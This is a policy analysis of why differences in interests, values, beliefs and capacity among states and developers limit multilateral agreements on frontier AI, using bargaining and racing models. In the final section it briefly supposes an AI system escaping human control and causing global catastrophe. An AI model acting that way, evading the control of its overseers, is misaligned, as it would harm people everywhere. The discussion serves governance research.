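# How differences in interests and values limit multilateral agreement on frontier AI

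## What an agreement on frontier AI requires, and how its parties can differ

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. One such model can write software, answer chemistry questions and translate a contract, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did a single job. Developers are the companies and laboratories that train these models. The case for common rules starts from the fact that a model trained in one country can do harm in another. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave cyberweapons and the design of dangerous chemicals as examples, and doubted that national regulation alone could manage such risks. An accord is an agreement among three or more parties, binding or not, on how developers build frontier AI or how anyone may use it, while an agreement between two parties is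 bilateral.

### Who builds it, and where matters stand

Training a frontier model, the long computation in which it learns from data, takes vast numbers of specialised chips. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single training run could come to require $100 billion in capital. Few organisations can afford that. Companies such as Google and OpenAI build the models, Nvidia and TSMC supply the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the data centres. Chatham House says these companies are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, though TSMC is Taiwanese. It puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion in 2025 and expected Chinese investment at $98 billion. The figures are not directly comparable because the American one excludes public money, but the two countries together outspend everyone else. Most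 developing countries have no frontier developer and depend on technology from one of the two.

As of early December 2026, no accord binds both the United States and China on frontier AI. The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In November, a group of governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Six American companies have signed a voluntary White House accord, whose first deadlines fall at the end of December (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

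### What an accord might ask for

The least demanding request is that developers report incidents, which means telling a government or other developers when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it. A developer that reported an incident would face some embarrassment and have to reveal some confidential information.

Outside evaluation goes further. Independent testers need access to a model to check whether it can, for instance, help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Governments mostly cannot get this access on their own. Chatham House notes that regulators lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers report or the access developers choose to give.

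Limits on training would cap the computing power used to train a model or forbid certain capabilities until safeguards exist. Such limits would require someone to track chips and data centres. Ho and colleagues divided the rule-making work of a possible international body into setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. They judged the first two useful for safe development and marked the last two only as "maybe".

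A pause would stop frontier training for a time. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called for one in November, as quoted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

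### Depth and breadth

These requests differ in depth, which is how far an agreement makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. The definition comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), a response to scholars impressed by how rarely states break treaties. The paper compares states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it picks easy pieces. Governments likewise seldom violate easy treaties, so a good record of compliance may show only that the treaties required little.

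Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because they raise the reward for cheating. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of retaliation against a cheat are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The parallel with AI is loose, but a pause on training would likewise need much better checking and much heavier penalties than a rule on reporting incidents. A developer that hides an incident gains a little, while one that trains in secret during a pause might gain a lead over every rival that kept its word.

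Breadth is how many of the relevant parties an accord includes. The Dutch copy of the Paris Declaration names nine governments and nine companies. The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names only six governments, adds a tenth company and four civil society groups, and describes the list as still open. The declaration is narrow because neither copy names the United States or China, where most frontier development happens.

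It is also fairly shallow. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits outside testers would not have to change anything. They also promise to have mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use, which could require more of a company that has none. If the US and Chinese governments signed the same text, the agreement would become far broader without becoming deeper. Adding a duty to stop training whenever an evaluator found a serious danger would make it deeper but might lead some signatories to leave.

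### Three ways in which parties differ

Heterogeneity is how much the parties to a possible agreement differ in interests, values, beliefs or capacities. In *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations*, a paper for the Asian Development Bank, Kelley (2010) called heterogeneity the core challenge of cooperation between states and divided it into three forms.

One is divergent preferences. States may want different solutions to a shared problem, or agree on the solution but disagree about who should bear the burden. Each may also want the others to keep the rule while it does not. Kelley adds the case in which several possible agreements would leave everyone better off, but the parties rank them differently. For example, two governments might both want outside evaluation of AI models, but one might insist on a public institute and the other on private auditors. Preferences over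 an AI accord are now far apart. On 1 December, ministers from several EU countries called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports.

Unequal capacity is a separate problem, because a state can want an agreement and still be unable to carry it out. Kelley was thinking of poorer states with limited administrative capacity, but in AI, rich countries can lack capacity too. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

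Kelley's remaining form of difference is in information and beliefs. It covers disagreement about facts, such as how dangerous the next generation of models will be. Chatham House argues that no international agreement can proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk. But Kelley also includes political norms here, such as norms about sovereignty and about how a state should govern its own people. Evidence can in principle settle the factual disputes, but it is much less clear that it can settle disputes over norms.

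Kelley also doubts that the number of members matters much in itself. She thinks a larger group does worse only to the extent that its members differ more. None of the three forms is fixed, since membership of an organisation can change what a state wants and can do. She drew both conclusions from regional bodies such as the European Union, most of which were trying to integrate whole economies, a much more demanding goal than an agreement on incident reports.

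### Interests and values

A party's interests are what it stands to gain or lose from an agreement, such as security, income or market position. Its values are what it considers right or legitimate, apart from what it gains. Negotiators have reasons to present interests as values. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the parties would still disagree if they shared the gains equally.

The test builds on a definition in *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, a paper on the sociology of conflict. Two parties have a conflict of interest when they want different outcomes from a decision on how to distribute a scarce resource. Once the distribution is settled, a pure conflict of interest ends, and any remaining disagreement is about values.

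The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips and licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, in order to keep its technological lead, VOA reports. If an arrangement gave both countries equal computing power, equal income from it and equal security, Washington would probably still object, because it wants a lead. That objection is about the size of its share, and neither side needs to think it wrong in principle for the other to own chips. The test is therefore whether an equal split would leave any complaint other than wanting a larger share. For chips it mostly would not, so the dispute is one of interests.

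Disputes over control of content are different. Suppose one government requires AI models to refuse criticism of the state, and another regards such a rule as a violation of free expression. Splitting the revenue from the models evenly between them would resolve neither objection. Interests may still play a part, since a government that censors its critics may be doing so to stay in office, but dividing the revenue differently would not address that interest either. The test is therefore better at classifying individual complaints than whole disputes.

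The distinction between interests and values has some experimental support. *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?* reports a study in which 127 pairs of people negotiated over either resources or values. The pairs negotiating over values generally reached worse joint results, but the pattern reversed after an exercise in which negotiators affirmed the other side. The participants were individuals doing a set task, while a foreign ministry answers to more people, so the study at most suggests that value conflicts are harder to resolve but not hopeless. Daniel Druckman, who studies conflict and negotiation, says that differing values make conflicts over interests more intense. A dispute over chips could therefore get worse if both governments came to describe it as a contest between political systems, even though chips can be divided.

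### The argument from difference

A common pessimism about accords on frontier AI can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. The parties differ widely.
2. Wide differences prevent agreement or make it shallow.
3. Political regime, economic openness and policy preference measure the differences that matter.
4. Developers share the position of their home states.

Political regime is how a state chooses and constrains its rulers, usually scored on a scale from autocracy to democracy. Economic openness is how much an economy trades and invests across its borders, or how few legal barriers it sets to doing so. A party's policy preference is the policy it would choose if it could decide alone. The first two premises are enough to support the pessimistic conclusion about states. The other two let someone draw that conclusion from national statistics and extend it to companies. If they were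 false, the conclusion about states could still be true.

The premise that the parties differ widely looks like the safest of the four. Chatham House says competition between the US and China has brought talks on global governance to a standstill, and the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) also suggests wide differences. Evidence that the parties want the same thing on the particular matter under negotiation would count against the premise, however far apart they are on everything else. There is a little such evidence. American and Chinese officials have discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, though VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that it was not yet working in mid-November.

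The claim that wide differences block or dilute agreement is more open to dispute. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it holds when a large group of states first negotiates a trade agreement, but expect it not to hold for follow-up agreements. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, used a bargaining model to show that adding less willing members need not dilute an agreement if each member may have its own target. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, object that depth has several dimensions, so the idea of a simple trade-off between depth and membership is probably misleading. Deep agreements among very different states would be evidence against the claim, as would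 shallow agreements among similar states, since these would suggest that something other than difference was making agreements shallow.

Chatham House attributes the deadlock between the United States and China to both wanting to reach the most powerful AI first. On this account, they are rivals because they want the same thing. This can still count as a difference in preferences under Kelley's broad definition, since each would rather win than see the other win. But if wanting the larger share counts as a difference, almost every failed negotiation confirms the premise that differences limit agreement, which makes the premise largely uninformative. To be worth testing, the premise has to mean that parties with less similar governments, economies or aims agree on less.

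The three indicators would look like a poor choice if states joined accords across lines of regime and openness as readily as within them, or if some other fact about states predicted membership better. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, is a reason for caution. In November the United States and nine partners in the initiative signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA lists India and the United Kingdom among those partners, alongside Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies with little electoral democracy. Chatham House observes that Pax Silica appeals to shared interests rather than democratic solidarity. One declaration about supply chains proves little about rules for building AI, but its members may have in common mainly their ties to Washington, which are not among the three indicators. The indicators also leave out capacity, which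 Kelley counts as one of the basic ways in which states differ.

Developers may not share their governments' positions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, but the United States is not listed among the governments that did. This is weak evidence, because the text obliges them to change little. A developer that accepted an expensive duty against its own government's wishes would be much stronger evidence. There are also reasons to expect developers and governments to agree. American companies have commercial reasons to resist costly rules, and their government currently prefers to shield them from regulation. Chatham House describes China's laboratories as state-directed. The wider problem with assuming that developers share their governments' positions is ecological inference, which means drawing conclusions about individual members from figures for the group. A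 score for American democracy or American trade is the same for every company in the country, so it cannot explain why OpenAI is on the Paris list and Google and Meta are not.

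## How differences between parties change what they can agree

A simple model can test the claim that wide differences block or dilute agreement. Suppose the parties bargain only over how strict a rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Zero means no rule, which is also the result if talks fail, and 10 might be a long pause on training. Each party has an ideal point, the strictness it prefers most, and accepts any rule that is nearer to that point than 0 is. A party with an ideal point of 4 accepts any rule below 8, because 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is.

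### Three parties on a line

Suppose three parties have ideal points of 4, 5 and 6. All of them would accept any rule below 8, but they would settle on one between 4 and 6, because all three would prefer 4 to a draft at 3, and 6 to a draft at 7. Where they settle within that range depends on bargaining skill.

If the parties are instead spread out at 1, 5 and 9, the average is still 5, but the party at 1 will accept nothing stricter than 2. A rule that needs every party's consent therefore cannot go above 2. The other two would sign it, since a weak rule is nearer to what they want than no rule. If they drop the reluctant party, they can agree on anything between 5 and 9. This is the simplest form of the trade-off between depth and breadth, where including all three parties means settling for a weaker rule than two of them could agree on.

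However, the limit on the rule depends on the ideal point of the least willing party whose consent the others need, not on the spread itself. Spreading the parties out lowers the limit only if it lowers that party's ideal point. Parties at 1, 2 and 3 are much more alike than parties at 4, 7 and 10, yet they can go no further than 2, while the more varied group can go up to 8. A statistic that measures how different a group of countries is, but not what its most reluctant member wants, does not show how far the group can go.

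The cap of 2 also depends on unanimity. If the parties at 1, 5 and 9 voted by simple majority, the rule would be 5, because the middle party and one of its neighbours would outvote any alternative. Some organisations have loosened their decision rules for similar reasons. Kelley cites the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which adopted "consensus minus one" in 1992. This lets it act without a state's consent if that state has grossly violated its commitments, and it used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has kept strong consensus rules, and Kelley thinks this makes its members' differences harder to manage.

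Voting helps less when no organisation exists yet. Gilligan points out that an electoral district that loses a vote in a national legislature still has to obey the law, whereas a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign. It can also sign and then cheat. The realistic assumption is therefore that every signatory to a new accord on frontier AI will have to agree to its terms, but who needs to sign is still an open question.

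### Paying for consent

The parties could also pay each other, which the model has so far ruled out. Suppose each party's loss equals the distance between the rule and its ideal point. Compared with no rule, a rule of 5 leaves the reluctant party 3 worse off, because it is now 4 away from its ideal point instead of 1. The party at 5 gains 5, and so does the party at 9, whose distance falls from 9 to 4. Together they gain 10, so they can compensate the reluctant party and keep most of the benefit. If each of them paid 2, the reluctant party would end up 1 better off than with no rule, and the other two would each end up 3 better off.

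Payments work even if the parties have already settled on the weak rule of 2. If they move from 2 to 5, the reluctant party loses 3 and the others gain 6 in total, so the others can compensate it and still be better off.

With side payments, the parties at 1, 5 and 9 can reach the same rule as the parties at 4, 5 and 6, because a rule of 5 minimizes the total loss for both groups. The varied group has a smaller net gain to share, 7 over having no rule, compared with 13 for the similar group. In this version of the model, differences reduce the gain from agreement but don't weaken the best rule.

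That result depends on some generous assumptions. The parties must have something to transfer, the reluctant party must believe it will be paid, and everyone must know roughly how much that party would lose under the rule. Its true loss is 3, but it could claim to lose 6 and the others would still gain from paying. Exaggerating may get it a larger payment, or may convince the others that no deal is possible. *The Conditions for Successful Collective Action Regarding Common Pool Resources* (1993), which drew on cases from fisheries, oil fields and the orange trade, stressed differences in information and stakes alongside differences in preference.

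The compensation needed also grows with the number of reluctant parties. If four parties sat at 1, they would lose 12 in total under a rule of 5, while the two keener parties would still gain only 10. The keener parties could not fully compensate them and would have to settle for a weaker rule. *The Evolution of Regional Integration Arrangements in the Developing World* (Chacha, 2011) makes a similar argument about trade blocs, that more members bring more varied preferences and more expensive side payments. Tests on 22 regional arrangements gave some support to the idea that size holds back integration, but stronger support to the idea that membership in overlapping blocs does so by dividing states' loyalties.

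### When the current policy lies between the parties

In all of these examples, every party wanted a stricter rule than the current one, and they disagreed only about how much stricter it should be. Suppose instead that the current policy is 5 and the two parties' ideal points are 3 and 7. Any stricter rule makes the party at 3 worse off, and any looser rule makes the party at 7 worse off, so no change suits both.

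Payments cannot make a deal possible in this case if each party's loss equals the outcome's distance from its preferred position. In a move from 5 to 6, the party at 7 gains 1 and the party at 3 loses 1, so compensating the party at 3 would use up the whole gain. A deal becomes possible if one party cares more about the issue than the other. If the party at 7 gains 3 from the move and the party at 3 loses only 1, any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both better off.

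The deadlock arises because the parties want to move the status quo in opposite directions, and the distance between them matters little. Two parties at 4.9 and 5.1 would be just as stuck, although they would have much less to disagree about. A dispute over how freely AI models may discuss politics could deadlock in this way if one government wants more control than exists now and another wants less. A duty to report serious incidents probably would not, because most governments currently share few or no such rules and could all prefer some shared duty to none. The same two governments could therefore deadlock on one subject and agree on the other without any change in their political systems.

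### Letting the keenest states go first

If the least willing party sets the limit, one remedy is to start without it. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) noted that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want, and argued that this can be a rational strategy. Gilligan explains the reasoning with eleven states, ordered from the keenest to the least keen, where the members vote on one policy for all of them. If all eleven join at the start, a simple majority chooses the policy that the sixth state prefers. If only the five keenest join, they choose the policy that the third prefers. (The original model required a two-thirds majority, which Gilligan says makes no substantive difference.) The founders can then admit other states as these become willing to meet the higher standard.

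The order in which parties join can affect the rule even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the parties at 5 and 9 have agreed on a rule of 7, and changing it requires every member's consent. A state with an ideal point of 4 then applies to join. As a founding member, it might have bargained the rule down towards 4. Now it must accept 7 or stay out, and it joins because 7 is nearer to its ideal point than 0 is. The party at 1 would still refuse, so the members would have to pay it to join or wait for its preferences to shift. In Kelley's terms, an organisation that sets strict conditions for entry is a club, and one that admits every state wishing to join is a convoy.

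If an applicant rejects a "take it or leave it" offer, the members still obey the rule, so the applicant may benefit from it without accepting any limits itself.

How much this matters depends on whether members can keep the benefits to themselves. A country can set a lower tariff for members of a trade agreement than for everybody else, so outsiders miss that benefit. But it cannot emit different amounts of ozone-destroying gas towards members and non-members. Gilligan puts stocks of biological weapons in the same class as the gas, since a state has only one stockpile. An agreement on frontier AI could produce some benefits that reach everyone and some that members can keep to themselves. If developers make their models refuse to help design a pathogen, people in every country are safer, whether or not their government signed. But members could withhold chips or testing methods from outsiders.

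In Gilligan's own model, which deals with benefits that nobody can withhold, five states pollute a shared environment. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2. Each would like the others to emit nothing. One of the four proposes a treaty that gives every member its own limit, and Gilligan compares a treaty among all five with one that leaves out the heaviest polluter.

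| | All five states | Without the heaviest polluter |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions of the proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Emissions of each of the other three light polluters | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Emissions of the heaviest polluter | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total emissions | 2.18 | 3.47 |
| Payoff to the proposer | −2.06 | −4.62 |
| Payoff to the heaviest polluter | −0.74 | −0.55 |

The payoffs are negative because they measure losses, so a number nearer zero is better. When the reluctant state joins the treaty, three of the keen states also cut their emissions more. Once the heaviest polluter reduces its emissions even a little, the others are better off than they need to be to stay in, so the proposer can ask them for further cuts. Each of those cuts benefits every other member, which lets the proposer ask for still more. The proposer cuts slightly less than it would in the smaller treaty, but the other members'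 extra cuts outweigh the difference.

This deal favors the state that pollutes most, which cuts its emissions by about a third, while three of the light polluters cut theirs by almost nine-tenths. A government might find those terms hard to defend at home, and the model doesn't include domestic politics.

The last row of the table shows a more serious difficulty, which is that the heaviest polluter does better outside the treaty than inside it. In Gilligan's model it signs only because, if any invited state refuses, the whole treaty fails for that round and all five states keep polluting as before while they bargain. Gilligan accepts that this assumption is a limitation, since real treaties usually come into force once a substantial number of states have ratified them. If the states that want the treaty would go ahead anyway, the heaviest polluter has good reason to stay out.

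The founders lose this threat if they admit states one at a time. By the time they ask the reluctant state to join, they have already made their cuts, and it has most of what it wanted from them. Starting with the most eager states is therefore much safer when members can withhold the benefits from outsiders. In a race for a technological lead, the result could be worse than free-riding, because the outsider might overtake the members while they held back.

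### One rule for everyone, or different rules

These two models lead to opposite advice about reluctant states because only one of them requires all members to adopt the same policy. In the model with eleven states on a line, they must, so a new member with a weaker ideal point pulls the policy down for everyone. In Gilligan's model, each state can have its own limit, so a keen state has no reason to pollute more just because a reluctant one has joined. Separate limits would not make the treaty any more attractive to the reluctant state, which wants to keep its own emissions high and everyone else's low.

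The trade-off arises even without voting. Gilligan describes a model by London, Slantchev and Stone in which a dominant state proposes what everyone should contribute, and no vote is held. The dominant state asks each member for the same share of national income. Because small states will not pay as large a share as big ones, the dominant state may prefer to leave some of them out. Requiring equal shares therefore brings the trade-off back. When Gilligan imposes a common limit on the five-state model, the limit becomes a weighted average of what all the members want, and for some combinations of ideal points no common limit is acceptable to everyone.

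Whether an AI accord needs a single rule for all members depends on what it requires. Duties on outside evaluation could differ between members, as emissions targets do, so a country with several frontier developers might promise far more than one with none. A complete pause leaves much less room for such differences, because a member allowed to keep training would not be pausing. The trade-off between depth and breadth should therefore be worse for a pause than for evaluation, even setting aside that a pause is harder to comply with.

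The historical examples fit this reading fairly well, though Gilligan chose them to illustrate an argument, not to test it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the world's market economies at the time. Its founders did not turn states away for being too protectionist, and India, one of the most protectionist, was an early member. The European Community, by contrast, adopted a common external tariff, which forced some members to raise their duties on frozen chicken and started a trade dispute with the United States. When European states planned a single currency, which requires a single monetary policy, they debated whether to admit the less committed states later.

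A large founding membership may still cause problems later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, distinguishes a trade-off at the founding from one that appears as membership grows. Both bodies decide by consensus in practice, so each new member is one more that the others have to satisfy. Some statistical evidence suggests that both increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect faded as more joined. This evidence does not show whether the newcomers' differences were responsible. Later members could have traded less for other reasons, and the early ones may have made the easiest tariff cuts first.

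### When differences help

In one body of theory, differences between parties make agreement easier. Keohane and Ostrom's collection *Local Commons and Global Interdependence* (1995) combined research on villagers who share a pasture or a fishery with research on states. Neither group can count on a central authority to enforce its agreements. The collection's two central variables were the number of actors and how much they differ.

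How differences between parties affect agreement depends on what they differ in. Parties that care about different things can each concede on what matters least to them, whereas two parties that want the same things with the same intensity have nothing to offer that the other values more. In *Heterogeneity, Linkage and Commons Problems*, Martin (1994) argued that differences in power and in the intensity of preferences may make cooperation between states more likely, provided that states can credibly link issues by making a concession on one conditional on a concession on another.

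With linkage, a difference in capacity can make up for a difference in preference, as in the case of the three parties at 1, 5 and 9. A rule of 5 leaves the reluctant party 3 worse off, so the others would have to pay it more than 3 in cash. Suppose they can instead give it access to a set of testing tools. The tools are worth 4 to the reluctant party because it has none, and sharing them leaves the others only 1 worse off. The reluctant party comes out 1 ahead, and the others keep 9 of their gain of 10. If all three already had the tools, there would be nothing to trade and the others would have to pay cash.

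The reluctant party still has to trust the others. If it adopts the rule today in exchange for tools promised for next year, the others could break their promise. Part of Martin's answer is that strict domestic ratification rules make linkage more credible, plausibly because a government that needs parliament's approval for a package cannot easily drop half of it afterwards. Martin also argued that demand for linkage rises when an international body requires more than a simple majority. This makes sense because a bare majority can ignore the states that disagree, whereas under unanimity the other states have to find out what those states would accept in exchange. The veto that holds the three-party rule down to 2 therefore also gives the keener parties a reason to look for a trade.

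Finus and McGinty (2019), in *The anti-paradox of cooperation*, went further and argued that differences between parties can hold together an agreement that would fail among equals. They studied agreements to provide a public good, such as clean air, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. Earlier models had produced the "paradox of cooperation", in which large agreements are stable only where there is little to gain from them. Researchers also commonly assumed that, without payments between members, fewer parties would stay in an agreement if they were unlike each other. In the working-paper version, Finus and McGinty (2015) set up a model that allowed any pattern of costs and benefits, and solved it with and without such payments.

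They found that, without payments, an agreement among all the parties can hold if those with the most to gain also have the lowest costs of contributing. The agreement then requires the most from parties that want the result anyway. With payments, it can hold under many more patterns of benefits and costs, and a very uneven distribution helps a good deal.

A simpler example shows why lopsidedness can help. Four parties can each put effort into safety, and all benefit from the total effort. Putting in q units of effort reduces a party's payoff by q²/2. The four parties' valuations of each unit of total effort add up to 10. If they all cooperate, each puts in 10 units, which is best for the group. A party that leaves chooses the effort that is best for itself, and the remaining three adjust their efforts to what is best for the three of them.

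| | Payoff from staying, before payments | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes: each of the four parties (values a unit at 2.5) | 50 | 59.4 |
| Unequal stakes: the party with most to gain (values a unit at 7) | 230 | 87.5 |
| Unequal stakes: each of the other three (values a unit at 1) | −10 | 27.5 |

When stakes are equal, every party would do better by leaving, so none has a surplus from which to pay the others to stay. When stakes are unequal, the three parties with little to gain each need a payment of at least 37.5 to stay, or 112.5 altogether. The party with most to gain can pay this and keep 117.5, which is more than the 87.5 it would get by leaving. The total benefit of cooperating is 200 in both cases, and only its distribution differs.

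The example assumes that that one party is able and willing to pay, that everyone knows the numbers, and that everyone agrees effort on safety is good. Unequal stakes would not help two governments that wanted to move the same rule in opposite directions, unless one of them cared much less about it than the other. "Difference" is therefore too broad a word for the pessimistic argument about AI, because parties that differ in wealth, in technical capacity or in how much they stand to lose may have more to trade than parties that are alike.

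Finding something the parties could trade is harder in frontier AI than in most of the cases behind this theory. Chips and technical knowledge are attractive things to offer because they are worth most to a party that lacks them. But they would also help that party build more capable models, so a government determined to stay ahead would be helping a rival catch up. Renting out computing power could be safer than selling chips, because the supplier can cut it off if the other side breaks the agreement. But the supplier could also cut it off for some other reason, and a government that expected this would want much more in return for signing.

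## When all parties fear the same disaster

One counterargument is that a shared danger makes differences in interests and values irrelevant. An AI system that escaped human control and caused a global catastrophe would harm democracies and dictatorships alike, so their governments would have the same reason to prevent it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. It calls the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to pause if the other also pauses, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

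Not every danger they list is shared, though. Along with war between great powers and loss of control over AI, they include the undermining of liberal democracy, which a government that rejects liberal democracy has little reason to fear. The reply works best for loss of control, because it would hurt whoever won the race.

### Disagreement about the odds

Suppose two parties must each decide whether to race or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A party that races alone and wins gets 10, and a disaster gives everyone −100. If the chance of disaster is p, the expected payoff from racing alone is 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

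Two parties with identical values can therefore agree on how bad the disaster would be and still choose differently, because they disagree on how likely it is. A party that puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent expects to gain 4.5 by racing alone, while one that puts it at 20 per cent expects to lose 12, so it pauses.

Experts' estimates differ by about this much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The 9 per cent threshold comes from invented payoffs, so the researchers' split near it is a coincidence. But if governments disagreed as much as these researchers, some could want to race while others wanted to pause.

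Kelley counted differing beliefs as a separate form of heterogeneity, and they can affect an agreement's terms as well as the decision to join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states more worried about AI would care less about preserving their sovereignty. The precedent is nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more, and states that took the danger seriously later accepted kinds of international inspections they had never allowed before. A government that thinks the risk from AI is small would presumably find such inspections too intrusive.

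Finke assumes that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would share a strong belief in its danger, partly because leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement comparing that danger to nuclear war. But scientists and executives can sign a statement that their governments do not believe. Even governments that agree the danger is serious may fear different things. Finke expects that some might worry most about mass unemployment and others about AI systems that escape control, and that they could therefore reject a joint expert council's decision on when to lift the limits.

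A difference in beliefs can also leave room for a deal. In the example, the confident party would stop racing for any payment above 4.5. If the worried party is indifferent to who wins, it loses 20 when its rival races, so any payment between 4.5 and 20 would leave both better off. The confident party would then have a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

### The fear of coming second

The example so far leaves out what happens to a party that pauses while its rival races. Suppose both now agree that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whether one or both of them race. Each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is racing in secret. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

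If a party races, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If it pauses, the chance is 6 per cent, because disaster can then happen only if the rival races. Racing therefore adds 14 percentage points of risk, but it gives the party a chance to win and to stop the rival from winning. The value of that chance depends on how the party views a victory by the rival.

| Rating of the rival's victory | Expected value of racing | Expected value of pausing | Chance of secret racing above which racing is better |
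|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.2 | −6.0 | 75% |
| −30 | −16.8 | −13.2 | 43% |
| −60 | −20.4 | −20.4 | 30% |
| −90 | −24.0 | −27.6 | 23% |

When the chance of secret racing is 30 per cent, a party races if it rates the rival's victory below −60, even though it believes that racing more than triples the risk of a disaster it considers worse than defeat.

If the party were certain that its rival would pause, racing would leave it worse off by 12, however much it hated the rival's values. Conflicting values matter here because they make coming second worse, so they matter only to the extent that the party fears it might come second. Good enough monitoring could therefore make values irrelevant, even though a shared danger does not. The rating also reflects conflicting interests, since a government may dread its rival's victory because it expects to lose territory or markets.

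One party's fear can be enough to make both race. If one party races, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent whether or not the other does. A party that knows its rival will race should therefore race too, even if it has no objection to the rival's values. This would change if a second racer made disaster much more likely.

A leading state might try to make its victory less frightening to its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that wants to signal that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to violate another state's sovereignty. It could do so by limiting its own future options or by making sacrifices up front. If this raised the rival's rating of defeat from −70 to −50, the rival would pause. The leading state could keep its values as long as it convinced the rival that it would not impose them.

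In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study distrust more formally. In their model, two firms can each stop developing for good, but each fears that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. They focus on a case where each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither firm gains by changing only its own) is a race that continues until disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

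Faster detection does not always help in this model. A firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first. At intermediate trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. A larger improvement restores it, because each firm then knows that the other will respond quickly if it stops. The firms have the same profits and face the same danger, and the model does not explain why one might think the other would never stop. The reason could be ideological rivalry or a record of broken promises.

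### How bad the disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues set out to show that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose either to race, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if they win, or to pause and make their work safe. A state that pauses is slower but can still win eventually. They measure the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1.

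The paper's formulas give the following ranges when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about who will win. In the unequal case, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides make the same choice.

| Stable outcome | Cost of disaster, equal states | Cost of disaster, unequal states |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Either both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
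| Leader pauses, follower races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

One state's lead over another can make a pause easier or harder to reach, depending on how bad the disaster would be. If the loss from disaster is 5, equal states might pause or race depending on how much they trust each other, while unequal states both pause. If the loss is 3, equal states could still agree to pause, but a follower would take advantage of a leader that paused.

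Hostility between the states weakens the effect of their shared fear of disaster. In the formulas, the outcome depends on the ratio between two drops in value, the drop from winning to disaster and the drop from winning to losing. For equal states, a mutual pause can be stable once this ratio reaches about 2.6. In the earlier example, winning is worth 10 and disaster −100, so a state that rates its rival's victory at 0 has a ratio of 11. A state that rates it at −60 has a ratio of 1.6, and two such states would race. Trusting each other to pause would not be enough to stop them, because the contest continues during a pause and one of them will eventually win.

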